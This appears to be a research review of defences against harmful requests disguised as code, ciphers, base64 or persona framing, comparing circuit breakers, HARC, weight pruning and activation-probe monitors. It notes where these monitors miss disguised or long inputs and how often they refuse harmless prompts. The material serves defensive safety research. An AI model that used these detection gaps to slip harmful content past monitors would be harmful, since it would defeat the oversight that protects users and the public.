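If a model internally represents the harm in an encoded request but answers anyway, its developer can train it to act on that representation, or add a monitor that reads the representation and stops the exchange. Both defences require the representation to be present. Damaging the model's ability to write harmful answers is more drastic, but might work even when the model doesn't represent the request as harmful.

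### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced an early defence of this type in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). Instead of teaching a model to write refusals, circuit breakers change the activations that accompany harmful text, so that the model can't continue it coherently. The method fine-tunes a copy of the model, keeps the original for comparison, and minimises

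$$L = c_1 \max\bigl(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{new}}(s),\, h_{\text{old}}(s))\bigr) + c_2\,\lVert h_{\text{new}}(b) - h_{\text{old}}(b)\rVert$$

Here $h_{\text{old}}$ and $h_{\text{new}}$ are activations in the original and the copy, $s$ is harmful text, $b$ is harmless text, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ set the balance between the two terms. The first term reaches zero when the activations for harmful text are perpendicular to the original ones. The second keeps the activations for harmless text where they were.

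The harmful training text includes answers, so in principle the method can interrupt a harmful answer whatever form the request took. But this works only if the answer's activations resemble those from training, which is less likely when the model replies with a program.

Chua and colleagues retrained circuit breakers on their two main models to compare with their own method, HARC. They scored the success of disguised requests from 0 (the model declined) to 1 (it fully complied). In Llama-3.1-8B, the average score over four kinds of disguised request fell from 0.430 to 0.120, but the score for requests in code form fell only from 0.350 to 0.277. In Qwen2.5-7B, the code score barely changed, from 0.417 to 0.392, even after the researchers made the training stronger and longer.

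Schwinn and Geisler (2024) argued in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that the first tests of this defence had overestimated its robustness. They considered attackers with access to a model's internals, not encoded requests.

### How HARC links harmfulness to refusal

HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, uses the four directions that Chua and colleagues had found, two at the prompt and two in the answer. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine between the harmfulness direction and the activation at the request's last token. Let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the cosine between the refusal direction and the activation at the template token that follows. For a harmful request, the loss is

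$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

with $m$ set to 0.5. Each term is a hinge, which shrinks as the cosine rises and stays at zero once the cosine reaches $m$. Suppose that a harmful request in a persona frame has cosines of 0.6 and 0.1. Its loss is 0 + 0.4, so training pushes up only the refusal signal. For harmless requests, the loss is $\max(0, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0, p_{\text{ref}})$, which penalises any positive reading. The same losses apply to the answer, using its own two directions and the average activation over its first 32 tokens.

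Nothing in these formulas multiplies one cosine by the other. The two signals become linked only because training raises both on the same requests.

The full loss has two more terms:

$$L = L_{\text{prompt}} + L_{\text{answer}} + L_{\text{refusal}} + 10\,L_{\text{KL}}$$

$L_{\text{refusal}}$ trains the model to write a refusal when the request is harmful. $L_{\text{KL}}$ is there to preserve capability. For each token of a harmless answer, it measures how far the new model's predictions have moved from the original's:

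$$L_{\text{KL}} = \text{average over } t \text{ of } \; \text{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\Vert\, p_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\bigr)$$

KL divergence is zero when the two sets of predictions match and grows as they differ more. This term has ten times the weight of the others because fine-tuning easily damages general ability.

Chua and colleagues trained a set of added weights about 1 percent the size of the original model. They applied the coupling at a few late layers, where harmfulness and refusal were most distinct, and recalculated the directions every 200 steps because training shifts the activations.

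### HARC's results on prose and on code

The average success score for disguised requests fell from 0.430 to 0.092 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.632 to 0.133 in Qwen2.5-7B. Average scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and instruction-following hardly changed. But the averages for disguised requests combine three kinds written in prose with one in code, and their results were very different.

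| Model | Prose, before | Prose, after | Code, before | Code, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.457 | 0.027 | 0.350 | 0.290 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.704 | 0.063 | 0.417 | 0.340 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.595 | 0.004 | 0.688 | 0.242 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.487 | 0.052 | 0.632 | 0.438 |

In the two smaller models, the prose score fell 17-fold and 11-fold, while the code score fell by less than a fifth. The larger models, especially Llama, improved more on code, though they started from much higher scores. These larger models may represent the harm in code more clearly, which would help the training work on code. Measuring their activations on code requests would test that.

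The smaller models' activations are consistent with the weak result. Chua and colleagues found that, after training, activations for prose requests that used persona frames or innocent-sounding wording had moved towards those for plain harmful requests. Activations for requests in code form still clustered with those for harmless requests, both at the prompt and in the answer.

### Coupling at the prompt and in the answer

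Coupling at the prompt teaches a model to refuse when it represents a request as harmful. If a request in code activates neither the harmfulness direction nor the refusal direction, the coupling cannot trigger a refusal, however strong it is. The model's first chance to refuse then comes when its answer begins to activate one of these directions. Chua and colleagues therefore argue for training at both the prompt and the answer.

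Their own comparison of partial versions supports it only weakly. The table gives success scores on requests in code form.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.350 | 0.417 |
| Refusal text only | 0.455 | 0.505 |
| Refusal text and capability term | 0.390 | 0.490 |
| The same, with coupling at the prompt | 0.270 | 0.270 |
| The same, with coupling in the answer | 0.220 | 0.330 |
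| Full HARC | 0.290 | 0.340 |

In both models, coupling at the prompt alone did slightly better on code than the full method, which couples at both places. Each test had 100 requests, so differences this small could be noise, but there is no sign that coupling at both places helps with code. The clearest benefit of the full method was that it refused fewer harmless prose prompts.

Coupling at the prompt may help with requests in code by strengthening a weak signal in borderline cases. The low readings on both directions came only from successful code requests, so those that failed may have carried some signal.

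The second row of the table matters for safety training in general. Training on refusals of prose requests made prose requests succeed much less often, but in both models it made code requests succeed more often. That increase may be partly due to chance, but refusal clearly did not carry over to code.

Chua and colleagues explain the poor result on code by saying that the coupling loss gives almost no training signal when an activation is perpendicular to both directions. The formula implies the opposite. For a cosine, the size of the gradient is

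$$\lVert \nabla_h \cos(h, v) \rVert = \frac{\sin\theta}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and $v$. It is largest when the two are perpendicular. A simpler explanation is that the training data apparently contained few or no harmful requests in code form, so the loss rarely had a chance to act on them.

The researchers suggest including such requests when extracting the directions. That seems sensible, provided that the harmless set contains code in the same form.

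Preference training is a useful comparison because it works on whole answers without using internal signals. On its own, it cut Llama's code score to 0.157, below HARC's 0.290, but the model then refused 49 percent of XSTest's harmless prompts. It made little difference to Qwen's code score (0.397). Preference training after HARC lowered the code scores to 0.060 in Llama and 0.190 in Qwen. Some of these reductions may only reflect the models refusing any request written as code, since there were no harmless code requests as controls.

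### Reasoning before answering

In *Deliberative Alignment*, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's reasoning models to recall written safety rules and apply them to a request before replying, which gives the models time to decode the request first. In their opening example, a model decodes an enciphered request in its reasoning, works out what the user wants, and refuses. They also reported that the training generalised to encoded prompts even though the safety data contained no such prompts.

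This result doesn't show that harm representations survive encoding. Once the model has written out the decoded request, the harmful content is in plain language, where the signals that work on ordinary prose can detect it. The defence may therefore work well on ciphers, which have a plain text to recover. With code or logic, a model can complete the program or proof without restating its purpose. Whether the model restates it probably depends on the instructions for such tasks in the safety rules.

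### Removing weights that support harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for individual weights that a model needs in order to write harmful answers. For each weight $W$, they calculated

$$I(W) = W \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{harmful answer} \mid \text{request})$$

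and averaged it over 412 harmful requests with answers. Setting the weight to zero changes $\mathcal{L}$ by roughly $-I$. A large negative score therefore marks a weight whose removal would make the harmful answers less likely. The researchers made a second list of weights that matter for ordinary instructions, removed that list from the first, and set the remaining weights to zero.

Removing 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of a model's weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, made harmful answers much rarer, even under conditions that normally make a model comply with harmful requests. Removing weights found from one type of harm, such as malware, also reduced others, such as hate speech. The models could still identify such requests and explain the danger. So the weights that produce harmful answers are largely separate from those that recognise harm.

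That separation is promising for encoded requests. HARC needs an existing harm signal that it can strengthen, whereas pruning affects how the model writes the answer, so it shouldn't depend on how the model represented the request. Orgad and colleagues tested this with 150 requests encoded in base64.

| Model | Average harmfulness, before | Average harmfulness, after | Clearly harmful answers, before | Clearly harmful answers, after |
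|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.139 | 0.016 | 20.9% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.112 | 0.027 | 17.8% | 3.1% |

"Clearly harmful" here means a score above 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average fell by 88 and 76 percent, but from a low starting level. Most base64 requests had failed on the unpruned models too, and each model's average came from only about 30 answers. The researchers left out Llama-3.1-8B because it couldn't decode base64, and dropped a letter-shifting cipher because none of the three models could read it. These exclusions were right, but they limit the results to one encoding and two models from the same family.

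The base64 test also included no harmless requests, and its results don't show whether the pruned models could still decode as well as before. A model that had lost some of its decoding ability, or had become more likely to refuse unusual text, would give the same figures. The second explanation is plausible because Orgad and colleagues found that pruning made the models more cautious in general. The pruned models refused more harmless questions about financial advice, and their largest loss in ability was in following instructions.

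Translation gives some further support, since pruning reduced harmful answers in all nine non-English languages tested. However, when requests were only translated, the scores were already low before pruning. The researchers present the study as a source of insight, not a defence ready for use.

### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues' Latent Guard leaves the model unchanged and monitors the end of the request. It compares the activation $h$ there with the average for harmful requests that the model refused, $\mu_H$, and the average for harmless ones that it accepted, $\mu_B$:

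$$\text{score}(h) = \cos(h, \mu_H) - \cos(h, \mu_B)$$

The defence classes a request with a positive score as harmful. Zhao and colleagues reported that it matched or outperformed the content guard Llama Guard 3 on several kinds of disguised request. It also kept working after fine-tuning weakened a model's refusals.

Latent Guard was tested on persuasive wording, added suffixes and prompt templates, but apparently not on code, mathematics or ciphers. There are reasons to expect it to have trouble with these. An encoded request may lie far from both averages. The sign of the score would then depend on a small difference between two low similarities, and the notation could easily change it. Latent Guard also reads the token at which Chua and colleagues found low harmfulness readings for code, and at which a word-frequency classifier outperformed it.

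### Anthropic's probe and the problem of late harm

AI companies have since built probes into the safeguards around their models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that Anthropic uses with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to detect requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads activations throughout each exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a separate language model also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

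The probe has to give a score at every token, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. An exchange that turns harmful halfway through has a harmless first half, and ordinary training would punish the probe for saying so. Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by averaging the probe's raw score $z$ over 16 tokens and then weighting the loss at each token:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}}$$

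Tokens that the probe already scores as harmful get the most weight. The probe can therefore give a low score early in an exchange and a high one later, which it would need to do for an encoded request whose meaning becomes clear only in the answer. Using every layer worked better than using a few, which fits the evidence that the best layer for detecting harm differs between models and notations.

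An earlier version of the safeguard used separate classifiers for requests and answers, and the answer classifier could not see the request. Some answers look harmless unless the reader knows what the user asked. Judging the request and answer together reduced the rate at which paid testers found serious weaknesses from 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand attempts. That comparison used language models as classifiers, but the same reasoning applies to probes, because attention can carry information from the request into the activations during the answer.

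In about 198,000 further attempts on the system with the probe, testers found one serious weakness. Cunningham and colleagues don't report results for encoded requests separately. Testers were free to try such requests, so the low total is mildly reassuring, but it can't show whether the probe or the second classifier stopped them, or how many the model failed to decode.

### Long inputs and Google DeepMind's probes

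*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that informed the probes Google DeepMind has deployed against cyber misuse. The paper's probes read only the request. The paper reports no separate results for encoded requests, although its collection of known attacks may contain some.

Their findings on length are still relevant to code, because a long program may have only a short revealing part. If each token in a passage of $k$ tokens scores $s$ and the other tokens score zero, the average over all $n$ tokens is $ks/n$. With 50 revealing tokens in an input of 10,000, the average would be 0.5% of $s$. Kramár and colleagues' long inputs consisted of ordinary code surrounding a harmful request in plain language. All four probes below were trained only on short inputs.

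| How the probe combines tokens | Short harmful requests missed | Long harmful inputs missed | False alarms on long harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest average over any ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest single tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |

A probe that averages over the whole input can miss nearly everything in long text, and one that reacts to single tokens raises constant false alarms. The researchers chose a ten-token window for further work, but it still missed 42 percent of harmful requests that a language model had rewritten as narratives. The rewritten requests were still in prose, so a change of notation can't explain these misses.

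### A probe that scores requests and answers separately

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe for Reflection AI's model Beam. The probe carries a small memory from token to token, so its score can depend on earlier text as well as the current activation. That could help when a program defines its terms in one place and uses them in another, though the researchers don't report testing it on encoded text.

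They also labelled each request, action or explanation within a conversation instead of the conversation as a whole. When they trained otherwise identical probes on the two kinds of label, the probe trained on the detailed labels was much better at locating harm. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.900 for requests and 0.863 for answers, while the probe trained on whole-conversation labels scored 0.641 and 0.614. The whole-conversation probe was slightly better at detecting whether a conversation contained harm, so a good score on that task doesn't show that a probe can locate the harm.

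### Acting on the request or on the answer

A defence that acts on the request can stop a harmful answer before it starts, but only if the model has represented the request's meaning by then. A defence that acts on the answer can catch harm that was missed in the request, and detection is easier if the model answers a cipher in plain English. But the model may already have produced some harmful text by the time the defence detects it, and an answer in code may be as hard to read as the request. Alfano and colleagues address the first problem by holding back each piece of text until the probe has scored it.

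Their probe gives the most direct comparison. It caught 71 percent of harmful requests and 62 percent of harmful answers at a strict threshold, and 95 and 92 percent at a looser one. When the researchers replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam, most alarms came before the answer began. For these attacks, then, the model usually represented something harmful by the end of the request. Encoded requests may well be different, since in Claude 3.5 Haiku the concept of the hidden weapon formed only during the answer.

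Neither kind of defence can detect harm that the model hasn't decoded. *Trojan-Speak* (2026) reports the same dependence on decoding as the cipher studies described earlier. Its probes failed on enciphered text until the model had learned the cipher. This is partly an advantage for a monitor, because a model that can't decode a request is also unlikely to give a useful answer.

### False alarms on harmless encoded text

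None of these defences comes with a measured rate of false alarms on harmless encoded requests. The nearest figures are for other harmless material.

| Defence | Harmless material | Refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| HARC on Llama-3.1-8B | XSTest prompts that sound harmful | 3.5% (10.9% before training) |
| HARC on Qwen2.5-72B | Prompts from CoCoNot, another test of needless refusal | 14.8% (2.7% before training) |
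| Anthropic's probe with second classifier | A month of user traffic | 0.05% |
| Google DeepMind's ten-token probe | Ordinary coding prompts | 0.7% |
| Google DeepMind's ten-token probe | Harmless cybersecurity requests | 6.7% |
| Reflection AI's probe | Long coding sessions | 0.56% |

A low rate on ordinary traffic is almost no evidence of how a safeguard treats rare kinds of text. If one harmless request in 10,000 were in a cipher and a safeguard refused every one, the overall rate would rise by only 0.01 percentage points, from 0.05 to 0.06 percent in Anthropic's case. The two Google DeepMind rows support this, with false alarms nearly ten times as common on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Cunningham and colleagues also found that their probe, used alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a language-model classifier did.

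These false alarms matter more for some notations than for others. Few people need a chatbot to answer in a substitution cipher, so a company might accept refusing all such requests, which is an assumption behind the CIFR benchmark. Base64 is harder to refuse because programmers use it routinely. A safeguard that flagged all code or mathematics would be useless, because these make up much of what people ask models to do.

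Reflection AI's probe shows that a monitor can avoid reacting to code in general. It flagged about 18 of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some of them a million tokens long. Its training data included a great deal of harmless agent work as well as harmful work, so code alone could not have served as a sign of harm. Cipher probes have mostly lacked that kind of training data, though it would be easy to produce.
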